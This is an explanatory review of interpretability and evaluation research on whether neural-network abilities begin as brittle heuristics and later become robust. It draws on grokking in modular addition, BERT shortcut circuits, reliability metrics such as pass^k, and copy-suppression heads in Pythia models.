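# Do New AI Capabilities Start Out Brittle and Become Robust Later?

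## The claim and how to test it

A neural network acquires its abilities during training, a long series of small numerical adjustments that reduce its errors on example data. Researchers who test a network partway through training, or who compare this year's model with last year's, often find an ability that works on some inputs and fails on others that look no harder. A common explanation is that a new ability relies on fragile shortcuts at first and becomes dependable only later. Whether that is usually true matters to anyone deciding how far to rely on a model, and to evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities and have to judge how seriously to take one success in twenty tries.

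The claim can apply to a single training run or to successive generations of models. Within a single run, the claim is that the network first gets a task right by a crude method and later by a better one. A language model's training run begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and continues with post-training on instructions, demonstrations or rewards. Across generations, the claim is that the first models able to do a task do it unreliably and later ones do it reliably.

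Evidence for one version of the claim does not automatically support the other. Within a training run, the network keeps its architecture, so a researcher can examine the same part at step 1,000 and at step 143,000. Between generations, the size, data and training method may all change together, and a model trained from scratch does not inherit its predecessor's partly formed mechanisms. Outsiders also often have only the models' answers to study. Evidence about mechanisms therefore comes from single runs, mostly of small models, while evidence about dependability in useful work comes from comparing generations.

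### Three meanings of "brittle"

In this report, a capability is a kind of task that a model can complete at better than chance on inputs it has not seen. The inputs must be unseen because a network can store its training examples, so researchers keep some data out of training and test on that. A network that answers correctly only on its training examples has memorized them. Generalization means answering correctly on the held-out data, and it sometimes appears long after the network has fitted its training data, an effect known as grokking.

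People call a capability brittle for at least three reasons. It may be inconsistent, meaning that the model can give different answers to the same question, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. It may be sensitive to perturbations, which are changes that should not affect a question's difficulty or whether it has a solution, such as new names in a word problem. Or it may rely on a narrow mechanism, a heuristic that gives the right answer on many of the task's inputs but not all. A narrow mechanism can be detected on unfamiliar inputs, where the heuristic gives wrong answers.

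One example is the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. When two sentences share many words, one often does imply the other, so a network can score well by counting shared words. This shortcut fails on "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, took a version of the language model BERT trained on this task and deleted parts of it. With 70% of the parts gone, the network still scored 74 to 76% on ordinary held-out questions but failed almost all of the questions designed to defeat shortcuts. They also produced twelve different networks by deleting half the parts, and all twelve scored within about 3 percentage points of the full network on ordinary questions. On one kind of trick question, their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. Held-out data from the same source as the training data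 cannot expose a narrow mechanism, because the shortcut works there too.

A model can be brittle in one of the three senses and not in another. A network that counts shared words is narrow but consistent, because it gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked the same question. A model with a sound general method may still fail on one try in ten. Such a model will sometimes fail the altered question in a perturbation test by chance, so the tester also needs repeated tries on the original question before attributing the failure to the alteration.

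### What may happen to the early method

If an ability begins with a heuristic, it could develop in several ways, and the popular picture of "brittle, then robust" covers only some of them.

A general method may replace the heuristic, which then fades. Or heuristics may accumulate, with later parts of the network adding exceptions and building on what the early parts compute. The two may coexist, so that the general method handles most inputs while the old heuristic still determines the output on a few. The order may also be reversed, with a general method arriving first and fading as training goes on. Or one method may be present from the start and only become more precise. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes something close to this last case for newly learned facts. The network quickly forms a rough and inefficient pathway for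 a fact, the layout of the pathway settles, and further training refines the computation inside it.

Replacement and accumulation can look identical from outside, since both end in a network that gets the trick questions right. One way to tell them apart is to remove the early parts from the finished network, which should do no harm if a general method has replaced them. Bhaskar and colleagues ran this test on BERT. Nine attention heads (a type of component described below) appeared in every one of their cut-down networks, including those that did not generalize at all, and the same nine were already there before the full network began to generalize. Several of them did little more than link repeated words. Yet removing the nine heads from the finished network badly damaged its accuracy on the trick questions. This is strong evidence for accumulation in this case, because it shows that the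 later parts depended on the early ones. It also means that nobody could have made this network more robust by cutting out its shortcuts.

*In-Context Algebra* (2025), which tracked models as they learned to solve small algebra puzzles from facts supplied in the prompt, offers a weaker hint in the same direction. The models first learned to copy a stated fact verbatim, then to copy it with its two terms swapped, and later to identify identity elements and rule out answers. This order recurred across training runs. The later skills appeared to build on copying, but the order alone does not prove that they depend on it.

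### Looking inside a network as it trains

Telling these histories apart requires checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different moments. Much of the work on language models uses Pythia, a family of open models. According to *Pythia* (2023), its developers wanted others to be able to study training dynamics and behaviour early in training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that the models have from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and were trained on 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Each model has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every thousand steps from 1,000 to 143,000.

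A step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so neighbouring checkpoints in the main part of training are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, and a short-lived stage can occur between them and be missed. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) narrowed the gap by adding a separately trained 160-million-parameter model with checkpoints every 50 steps around the period of interest. The results of a single run may also be a fluke of its random starting point, so *PolyPythias* (2025) supplied nine more training runs at each size it covered. All of these models are small by 2026 standards.

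*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a language model as a stack of layers that read from and write to a shared store of numbers at each position in the text. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, one might carry a name from the start of a sentence to its end. Other blocks, made up of units called neurons, transform the information at each position separately. Because every part adds its output to the shared store, a researcher can ask what a single part contributed. The small set of parts that carries out a given task is called the circuit for that task.

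Researchers find a part's role by interfering with it. They may remove a head by replacing its output with something uninformative, typically its average output over other texts. If performance collapses, the head was necessary. They may also test whether a proposed circuit is sufficient by neutralizing everything outside it and checking whether performance survives. A more delicate method, activation patching, copies activity from one input to another. In Kendiukhov's example, one sentence places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the other concerns the Colosseum. The researcher records a part's activity on the Eiffel Tower sentence and writes it into the same part while the model processes the Colosseum sentence. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that part has a causal role in recalling where the landmark is.

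Repeating such measurements at many checkpoints gives a history that is easy to misread. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) followed pieces of programming-language grammar, such as the keyword "for", through pretraining. The model's error on them reached its lowest level within the first 4% of training, but the set of neurons that represented them kept changing. A change in the neurons involved therefore doesn't prove that the model is using a new method. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) discuss circuit studies on Pythia in which the overall mechanism similarly stayed consistent while the participating neurons fluctuated. They conclude that a claim about an individual neuron is usually at the wrong level of description.

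A part can also stay in place and change its effect. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), one attention head helped with a task early in training, but by step 32,000 the model did better without it. Over the same run, the number of parts needed to recover 80% of the task effect fell from 24 to 13, with a small rise along the way. In BERT, by contrast, the smallest subnetwork that could match the full network on trick questions grew sharply as the model began to generalize. Such growth or shrinkage is suggestive, but removing the early parts late in training gives better evidence about whether they were replaced.

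### Random and systematic failure

For most large commercial models none of this is available, so testers have to rely on counting successes. The two main measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, which have to get things right every time. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run automatic checks on ten programs and keep the one that works.

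If a model succeeds on a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k.

The benchmark score is the average of these values over tasks. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time overall. The erratic model has a 90% chance of being right on every attempt at every task, while the patchy model is always right on 90% of tasks and always wrong on the other 10%. With four attempts per task, they score as follows.

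| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 0.9 | 0.9999 | 0.6561 |
| Patchy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A tester can distinguish the two models with four attempts per task, but not with one, provided that the tester computes the measure for each task and then averages. Raising the overall 0.9 to the fourth power would wrongly give the patchy model 0.6561 as well. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) warn against this error in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. They also warn against estimating p from a few tries and then raising the estimate to a power. For example, six successes in eight tries give an estimate of 0.75, and 0.75 to the fourth power is about 0.32. The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of four tries that contain only successes, which is 15 out of 70, or about 0.21.

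Their framework also shows when to add tasks and when to add tries per task. An average score is uncertain partly because tasks differ and partly because results vary from run to run. Adding tasks reduces both sources of uncertainty, while adding tries at the same tasks reduces only the second. With 100 tasks drawn at random and ten tries at each, the standard error is about 0.01 for the erratic model, whose results vary only from run to run, and 0.03 for the patchy model, whose results vary only between tasks. More tries at the same tasks would not reduce the patchy model's standard error.

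Real models fall between these extremes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats a low pass^k alongside a high pass@k as a sign that success depends heavily on chance exploration. In the original retail test by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every attempt at every task had had the same independent chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%. Much of the failure must therefore have been concentrated in particular tasks.

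A model that never gets a task right may give the same wrong answer every time or a different one each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases by asking models the same questions at least 30 times and splitting their error into bias, the pull towards a particular wrong answer, and variance, the scatter among answers. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. In the Qwen3 family, bigger models made fewer errors overall. The share due to variance fell with size on easy questions, but held steady or rose on the hardest ones. So as new generations of models improve, their random errors won't necessarily disappear before their consistent ones.

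Running the same task many times reveals random failures, and retrying may be enough to fix them if there is a reliable way to check the answers. Finding systematic failures requires new inputs, chosen so that a suspected heuristic gives the wrong answer. Repeating the same inputs doesn't help find these failures and can even hide them. If a benchmark happened to contain only tasks from the 90% that the patchy model gets right, the model would score a perfect pass^k for any k.

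### Is the claim trivial?

Anything that improves gradually from never succeeding to always succeeding must at some point succeed half the time. If its chance of success is then the same on every task and attempts are independent, its pass^4 (the chance that four attempts at a task all succeed) is about 0.06. So "unreliable first, reliable later" might be true of any skill gained gradually, in which case we would learn nothing about AI from it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post about how suddenly AI might transform the economy, relays a more general version of this argument from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that whenever people can build an impressive thing, they could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier.

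The objection is right about the bare claim. To be worth testing, the claim must also say that early failures fall on the inputs where a specific simple rule gives the wrong answer, and that interfering with the parts of the model behind that rule changes those failures. Weakness alone gives no reason to expect either. A model that must choose between two names should be right about half the time if it knows nothing, but it can do worse if it follows a wrong rule. Dahiya and Blondin found some Pythia models that went through a period of scoring clearly below half, even as one model's general prediction of text kept improving.

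That addition makes the claim falsifiable. Early errors might show no pattern across inputs, which would mean the model was just noisy. Or the ability might appear so abruptly that there is hardly any early stage to examine. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports abilities that appeared abruptly, at points in training that varied with the model's random starting values. Inserting attention patterns from later in training into an earlier checkpoint of the same model could make the ability appear sooner. In such cases, the earlier model seems more likely to have lacked a necessary component than to have relied on a bad shortcut.

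## Modular addition: memorized answers first, an algorithm later

In modular addition, numbers wrap round to zero when they reach a fixed value called the modulus. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 makes 2, because 14 is 2 more than 12. With a modulus of 97, there are only 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the rest. Small networks trained this way first memorize their examples and learn a general method much later. This is one of the few cases in which researchers have worked out the final method in detail.

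### The original experiment

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in the missing entries of tables like these. Each network had about 400,000 parameters and received numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicated that 13 comes after 12. The tables covered addition, subtraction, division, several polynomials and the composition of permutations. For each run, the researchers trained a network on a random share of a table's equations and tested it on the rest.

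Their best-known result comes from division modulo 97, with half of the equations in the training set. The network got almost all of its training equations right within 1,000 steps. On the held-out equations, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000 and approached perfect accuracy only near step 1,000,000. Its loss on those equations, which is highest for confident wrong answers, rose for most of the first 100,000 steps. The usual practice of stopping when held-out results get worse would have ended the run long before it succeeded.

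The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. On one permutation task, with 25 to 30% of the table in training, removing another 1% lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. With much larger training sets, accuracy on the training and held-out equations tended to rise together. On some tables, the networks failed to generalize at all. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they memorized the training equations but never generalized within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table.

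### Addition by angles

Power and colleagues noticed circular patterns in the weights of networks that had learned modular addition, but they did not work out how the networks added. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked this out for a one-layer transformer that they had trained on 30% of the sums modulo 113. The transformer represents numbers as positions on a dial and adds them by rotation, just as moving a clock's hour hand forward 5 hours from 9 brings it to 2.

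1. Turn each number into an angle. Each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network stores an angle A as two numbers, cos A and sin A.
2. Combine the two angles. The network holds only sines and cosines, so it uses the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. Here they give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°, which is the position of 2 on the dial.
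3. Score every possible answer. An answer at angle C gets the score cos(A + B − C), which the network computes as cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C. The right answer, 2, scores 1. Its neighbour 3 is 30° away and scores 0.87.
4. Repeat on other dials and add up the scores. On a dial where each hour is 150° instead of 30°, the right answer again scores 1, but 3 scores −0.87. The totals are now 2 for the right answer and 0 for its neighbour, and no other wrong answer gets more than 1.

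The last step matters because a single dial separates the answers poorly. With a modulus of 113, the best wrong answer on any one dial scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five dials, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the dial with frequency k, the number a has the angle 2πka/113. Networks with other random starting points used the same method, but with three or four dials and different frequencies.

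Nanda and colleagues also interfered with the network's calculation to test whether it uses the sines and cosines they had found in it. Its loss rose considerably when they removed any one of the five frequencies from its answer scores, and fell by 70% when they kept only those five. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the network's 512 neurons with formulas of the expected trigonometric form, and accuracy did not change.

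### What happened during the plateau

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final method, they could look for it earlier in training. They measured how well the network did when they kept only the five frequencies in its output, and how well it did on its training sums when they removed those five. Memorized answers should survive the removal fairly well because they are spread across all frequencies, but the angle method should not.

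For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorized the training answers. Its training loss fell just as well with the five frequencies removed. From epoch 1,400 to about 9,400, neither training loss nor test loss moved much, but removing the five frequencies damaged the network's answers on the training data more and more. The network was gradually switching to the angle method on sums it could already answer from memory. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the test loss fell steeply, and the total size of the weights dropped sharply as the memorized solution disappeared. Nanda and colleagues call these three phases memorization, circuit formation and cleanup.

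So the general circuit was largely in place before it helped the network with new sums, probably because memorized answers interfere. On a sum outside the training set, the memorizing parts still raise the scores of some answers, usually wrong ones, and the angle method has to outweigh them before the output changes.

Nobody could have used these measurements to forecast the jump in that first run, because computing them requires knowing which five frequencies the finished network will use. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

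### Why the general method wins

A network that already answers every training sum correctly seems to have no reason to change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, found one in weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It amounts to adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

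Here α sets the strength of the penalty. Even when the network gets every answer right, it can lower the prediction loss by giving those answers higher scores, which makes it more confident. Higher scores normally require larger weights, which raise the penalty. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores from small weights. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one, training can keep reducing the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorizing one.

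This explains why the network changes, but for the change to be delayed, the general circuit must also be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two lookup tables, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training data. Generalization was delayed when the fully correct table was both more efficient and slower to learn. When they made it less efficient, test performance never improved, and when both tables were equally quick to learn, there was no delay.

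The general circuit is not always the more efficient one. A memorizing circuit has to store something extra for nearly every new example, while a rule that already gives the right answer needs no change. Memorization should therefore require larger weights as the training set grows, while the rule should not. To test this, the researchers trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorized. The weights these networks needed to reach a given score grew with the number of examples, but this did not happen in networks that relied almost entirely on the angle method.

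So there is a critical training set size, below which memorizing is more efficient than the general method. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that a network that had already learned the general method would lose it if training continued on too few examples. They believed nobody had reported this before. They trained networks on the full addition table until every answer was right, then continued training on only a subset of the same sums. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero. The theory also correctly predicted that changing the strength of weight decay would not move this threshold. They call the effect ungrokking and also found it on other tasks.

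Ungrokking is good evidence for the theory because it is hard to explain as ordinary forgetting. Networks often lose an old skill when they train on new material, but these networks had no new material. Ungrokking also means that a general method lasts only as long as the training conditions favour it.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally matched. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training sums, at least six ended with accuracy that had risen late and only partway. One of these levelled off at 83%. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before getting everything right.

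The main difficulty for this theory is that grokking can happen without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their division run, although they also found that weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other techniques. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalize without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete, and suggest that even without weight decay, training has a weaker tendency of its own towards efficient solutions.

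Other work also suggests that competing circuits are only one possible cause of delayed generalization. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributes the delay to the overall size of the weights, since networks can fit their training data over a wide range of weight sizes but generalize only within a narrower one. The paper uses this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) finds delayed generalization even in linear regression, which has no circuits in the usual sense.

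### How long the delay lasts

If weight decay drives the change, the delay should depend on how quickly it shrinks the weights and how far they have to shrink. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turned this into a formula. Up to a constant factor,

delay ≈ (1/γ) × ln(V_mem / V_post)

where V_mem is the sum of squared weights when the network has memorized its training data, V_post is the same sum after it has generalized, and γ is the fraction by which the sum shrinks per step. In the simplest case γ is the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) multiplied by the weight decay. The logarithm appears because the shrinkage is exponential, like radioactive decay.

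They tested the formula in 293 runs, mostly on modular addition. Across seven moduli, the predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. The formula also accounts for the absence of a delay on a problem called sparse parity. There, the general solution had larger weights than the network had when it first fitted its training data, and in all 15 runs the network generalized at the same time as it memorized, or slightly before.

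Weight decay had to fall within a limited range, as ten runs at each setting showed for addition modulo 97:

| Weight decay | Runs that generalized | Average step at which they did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

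The network kept its memorized solution for all 15,000 training steps when weight decay was too weak to move it off. Too much weight decay prevented the network from building up the large weights that memorization needs.

The general pattern is better supported than the exact predictions. Truong and colleagues report a predicted delay of 1,251 steps at their standard settings, against a measured average of 1,000. But putting their approximate figures for the weights (3,900 before and 300 after) and their fitted shrinkage rate of 0.0014 into the formula gives about 1,830 steps. The three successful runs at a weight decay of 2.0 are also hard to reconcile with the formula, which predicts no delayed transition when the weights are about the same size before and after, as they were in those runs. Their method for forecasting the delay at the moment of memorization is off by about 35% on average,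 but it is still useful for deciding whether to stop a run, and it needs no knowledge of the final circuit.

### How easily it fails to happen

Some networks do not generalize even after long training. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained simple networks on 20% of the sums modulo 97, using the same training sums every time. Of five two-layer networks that differed only in their random starting points, four generalized, after delays of between 20,000 and 210,000 steps. The fifth had not generalized when the run ended at step 400,000. Four-layer networks failed in all five runs and never memorized the training set. Depth alone does not explain this, because four-layer networks succeeded in all five runs with wider layers, a higher learning rate and weaker weight decay. With suitable settings for each design, transformers and simpler networks had similar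 average delays, of 50,800 and 45,600 steps.

Small changes inside a transformer can also affect when it generalizes. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) varied only where the network rescales its internal signals to a standard size. Rescaling the input to the neuron layer sped up generalization the most. When they rescaled only the signals that determine where attention goes, the network did not generalize within 10,000 epochs. They found that the memorized solution relied heavily on the size of the signals entering the neuron layer, so rescaling those signals seems to remove a shortcut.

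Some of the variation is close to pure chance. Ootani (2026), in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, reports that changing only how the computer rounds its arithmetic reversed the outcome for 16 to 19% of random starting points, while the overall success rate stayed about the same. A single run is therefore weak evidence about whether a set-up can generalize. Ootani also trained networks of 12,000, 1 million and 50 million parameters on small addition tables, with twelve runs per setting. With a weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3, every run succeeded at every size. With 0.01, ten runs succeeded at the smallest size, eight at the middle size and one at the largest. The larger networks may simply have needed more than the 15,000 epochs they got.

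That makes it hard to interpret a greatly extended training run in *Too Big to Think* (Barron and White, 2025). They trained transformers on ordinary sums and differences of single digits and withheld four expressions: 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. A model with 1,460 parameters answered all four correctly in each of ten attempts, while one with 10.6 million parameters answered none correctly, even after 1.5 million training steps. Barron and White take this as a sign that memorization can be a stable end point for a large model rather than a stage it passes through.

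That may be so, but the run was a poor test of it. The learning rate was at most one millionth and the weight decay was 0.1, so weight decay could have shrunk the weights by only about 14% over the whole run. With Truong and colleagues' standard settings, the same shrinkage takes about 150 steps. There was also only one run, with only four unseen expressions to test. The small model's success was limited too, since it got none of the new additions right when Barron and White tried it on sums with numbers up to 19.

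### A new ability rather than a repaired one

Grokking doesn't fit the pattern of a fragile ability becoming dependable very well, though it is sometimes cited as the model case. During the plateau, these networks had only memorized answers and generally did no better than chance on unseen sums. Their first real ability to add came later, and it worked on nearly every sum in the table as soon as the transition was over. A brittle stage would have required a rule that worked on some of the new sums and failed on others.

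There are two partial exceptions. In a run by Manir and Rupa, accuracy on unseen sums stayed at 19.9% for thousands of steps before the jump. They describe this as near chance, but with 97 possible answers chance is about 1%. Their network probably added its representations of the two numbers together first, so it could not distinguish 30 + 50 from 50 + 30. With 20% of the table in training, it would have memorized the reversed version of about 20% of the unseen sums. This is a real but very limited ability on new inputs, and it came from the network's design rather than from a learned heuristic. The other exception is the group of runs that Varma and colleagues saw stuck at middling accuracy. Their theory is that memorized answers competed with the general method and caused the errors. On that view, the general method was sound, and the network became more accurate as the interference faded.

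The general method replaced the memorized solution here, unlike in BERT, where later parts of the network depended on the early attention heads. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything but the five frequencies from the finished network's output, the network did slightly better, so whatever remained of the memorized solution had been slightly hurting its performance.

The change was also less sudden than people often say. In the division run, accuracy on new equations began rising around step 100,000 and approached its maximum near step 1,000,000. That looks abrupt only on a logarithmic scale. In the addition network, the general circuit grew for 8,000 epochs before the test loss dropped. Singh and colleagues found that the internal features of their networks changed continuously through training, which counts against a theory that networks first fit the data with nearly fixed features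 and only later start to learn useful ones.

A late jump in test accuracy does not guarantee that a network has found the intended method. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, trained transformers on invented facts that had to be combined in pairs, as when someone finds the birth year of Barack's wife by first recalling that she is Michelle. With one mixture of training questions, accuracy on new combinations rose late, just as in grokking, but the networks reached the answer without identifying the intermediate person. These networks could memorize new facts but could not combine them with the old ones. Networks that did identify the intermediate person did better, but only when the new fact came first in the chain. The detailed work on modular addition is valuable partly because it rules out this kind of false positive.

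Even on modular addition, networks do not always memorize first. When Nanda and colleagues put 60% or more of the sums into the training set, their network generalized immediately. It also did so with only 30% of the sums when the modulus was 401, because that was still about 48,000 examples. A long period of memorization before generalization requires a training set small enough to memorize easily but large enough that the network eventually learns the rule.

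Varma and colleagues' explanation of the sharp transition assumes that there are only two kinds of circuit, one that memorizes and one that solves the whole problem, with no partly correct rule in between. They expect realistic tasks, by contrast, to involve many circuits that vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. Predicting text offers many rules that are easy to learn but right only some of the time, such as repeating a word that has just appeared, so a brittle stage is more likely there than in modular addition.

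## Tracking names in a sentence: a wrong rule before the right one

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", because John is the giver. Researchers call this task indirect object identification, since Mary, the receiver, is the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, does it. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of sentences. In effect, it finds the names, discards any that appears twice and outputs the one that is left.

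A cruder rule is to repeat a name that has already appeared, which favours John because his name appears twice. Dahiya and Blondin found that Pythia models go through an early stage in which this kind of copying makes them worse at the task than random guessing.

### Worse than guessing

Dahiya and Blondin counted an answer as right if the model gave Mary a higher score than John, so chance was 50%. The accuracy of the 160-million-parameter model began near 50%, fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 (1.4% of the way through training), and later rose to nearly 100%. Accuracy fell to 29.3% in the 410-million-parameter model and 36.3% in the 1-billion-parameter model. The smallest model's loss on ordinary text dropped from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000, so anyone watching only the loss would have seen steady progress.

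The dip also appeared in all nine additional 160-million-parameter runs from *PolyPythias*, where the lowest accuracy ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%. It persisted with new names and new sentence patterns. At its low point, the original model got only one of 34 sentences with freer wording right.

Even so, the model would rarely have written "John" at that stage, because its top-rated next word was neither name on 98.67% of the sentences. A test that asked for the exact word would have shown accuracy near zero and missed the wrong rule. The dip is also easy to overlook because it occurs at early checkpoints with poor performance. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* followed the same task in the same family of models, but treated circuits from such checkpoints as generally not meaningful. It reported that performance generally did not fall once a model had begun to learn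 a task.

### Copying causes the error

To measure how strongly a model favours one name, Dahiya and Blondin subtracted the repeated name's score from the correct name's. Because these scores are logarithmic,

score gap = ln(probability of the correct name / probability of the repeated name).

At step 2,000, the average gap in the 160-million-parameter model was −0.753, so John was about twice as probable as Mary. By the end of training, it was +3.79, so Mary was about 44 times as probable as John.

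To find the attention heads causing the error, the researchers replaced each head's output in turn and selected the 21 heads, out of 144, whose replacement shifted the model toward Mary. They then replaced the output of all 21 at once, on names and sentence patterns they had not used to select the heads. The substitute was each head's average output over many sentences without a repeated name, because output from a single sentence might have carried over that sentence's names. The gap improved by 0.80, and the same procedure improved it by 0.29 and 0.38 in the two larger models.

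A separate comparison on the 160-million-parameter model tested whether other groups of similar heads would have the same effect. The chosen heads improved the gap by 1.09, while none of the 200 other groups improved it by more than 0.06. The result was less clear in the separately trained 160-million-parameter model, where the chosen heads improved the gap by 0.319 and the best of the 200 groups improved it by 0.316.

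That test shows that the heads do harm, but not that they copy names, so Dahiya and Blondin changed the name that the heads read. They left the sentence as it was and replaced only the information that these heads took from the first "John" with information from a sentence that had a different name in that place. John's score fell by 2.0 and the substituted name's score rose by 2.3. John's score fell and the other name's rose in all four models, so the heads were passing on whichever name they read.

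Plain copying is enough to explain the early error, since there are two Johns to copy and only one Mary. The model does not seem to have a separate rule of choosing the repeated name. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with a third name, accuracy in choosing between Mary and John rose from 30.9% to 50.4%, so the model had no overall preference between names that each appeared once. Two mentions of the same name also had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects, so the match itself gave no extra boost.

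### The second mention first hurts, then helps

The second "John" is also how a reader knows that John is the wrong answer. To see how the model used it, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the model's internal activity at that word, in three of its twelve layers, with random numbers of the same overall size.

At step 2,000, disrupting the second "John" improved the gap from −0.753 to +0.167. In the finished model, the same disruption reduced it from +3.79 to −0.336. Replacing the activity at that position with activity from a sentence with "Alice" there had almost the same effect as replacing it with random numbers, so the effect came from losing the original information rather than gaining a new name. Disrupting the first "John" helped at both stages and disrupting "Mary" hurt at both, so only the second "John" went from harmful to useful.

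### A head that overrides the copying

The finished models have a type of head that the early ones lack. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes one in GPT-2 small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love", because it has just appeared. The head attends to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text.

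Dahiya and Blondin searched each finished Pythia model for the head that contributed most to the preference for the right name, then traced it back through training. In the 160-million-parameter model, this head directed less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" at step 2,000, 85% at step 3,000 and 93% at the end of training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists the same head in the finished model as a copy suppressor and lists four other heads that copy names.

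They then copied the finished head's parameters into the same position in the early model and changed nothing else.

| Model | Accuracy at the low point | Accuracy after the transplant | Gap at the low point | Gap after the transplant | Gap at the end of training | Share of improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 31.7% | 68.7% | −0.753 | +0.849 | +3.790 | 35.3% |
| 410 million | 29.3% | 89.3% | −0.702 | +1.876 | +3.093 | 67.9% |
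| 1 billion | 36.3% | 81.0% | −0.543 | +0.984 | +3.226 | 40.5% |

Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads together recovered at most 10.7%. Multiplying the early head's output by sixteen raised accuracy in the smallest model to only 36.3%, so the head was not simply too weak and had to learn a different computation.

The transplanted head relied on the early model's internal signals, so those signals must already have been good enough for it to locate the repeated name in many sentences. *Detection Without Suppression*, a paper about the same dip, partly supports this. During the dip, a simple classifier could detect with 99% accuracy whether the name was a repeat, using the model's activity at the second "John". But the same classifier reached about 89% on an untrained model, so most of that signal did not come from learning.

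The suppressing head is only part of the method. In the 410-million-parameter model, adding eight heads that promote the correct name raised the recovered share from 67.9% to 88.1%. In the finished models, neutralizing the suppressing head shrank the gap, but accuracy was still 78%, 90% and 99%, in order of model size.

These experiments meet the standard set earlier for a non-trivial version of the claim. But the model first had a habit of copying, which is probably useful in much ordinary text but gives the wrong answer here. While it scored below chance, it had no ability at this task to call brittle.

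### What became of the copying heads

The finished method still uses copying. In GPT-2 small, the heads that supply the answer copy whichever name they attend to, and Wang and colleagues found other heads that steer the copying heads' attention away from John. Suppressing heads also depend on copying, because they act on words that earlier parts of the model have already predicted. In this respect, the later parts built on the early rule instead of replacing it, much as in BERT.

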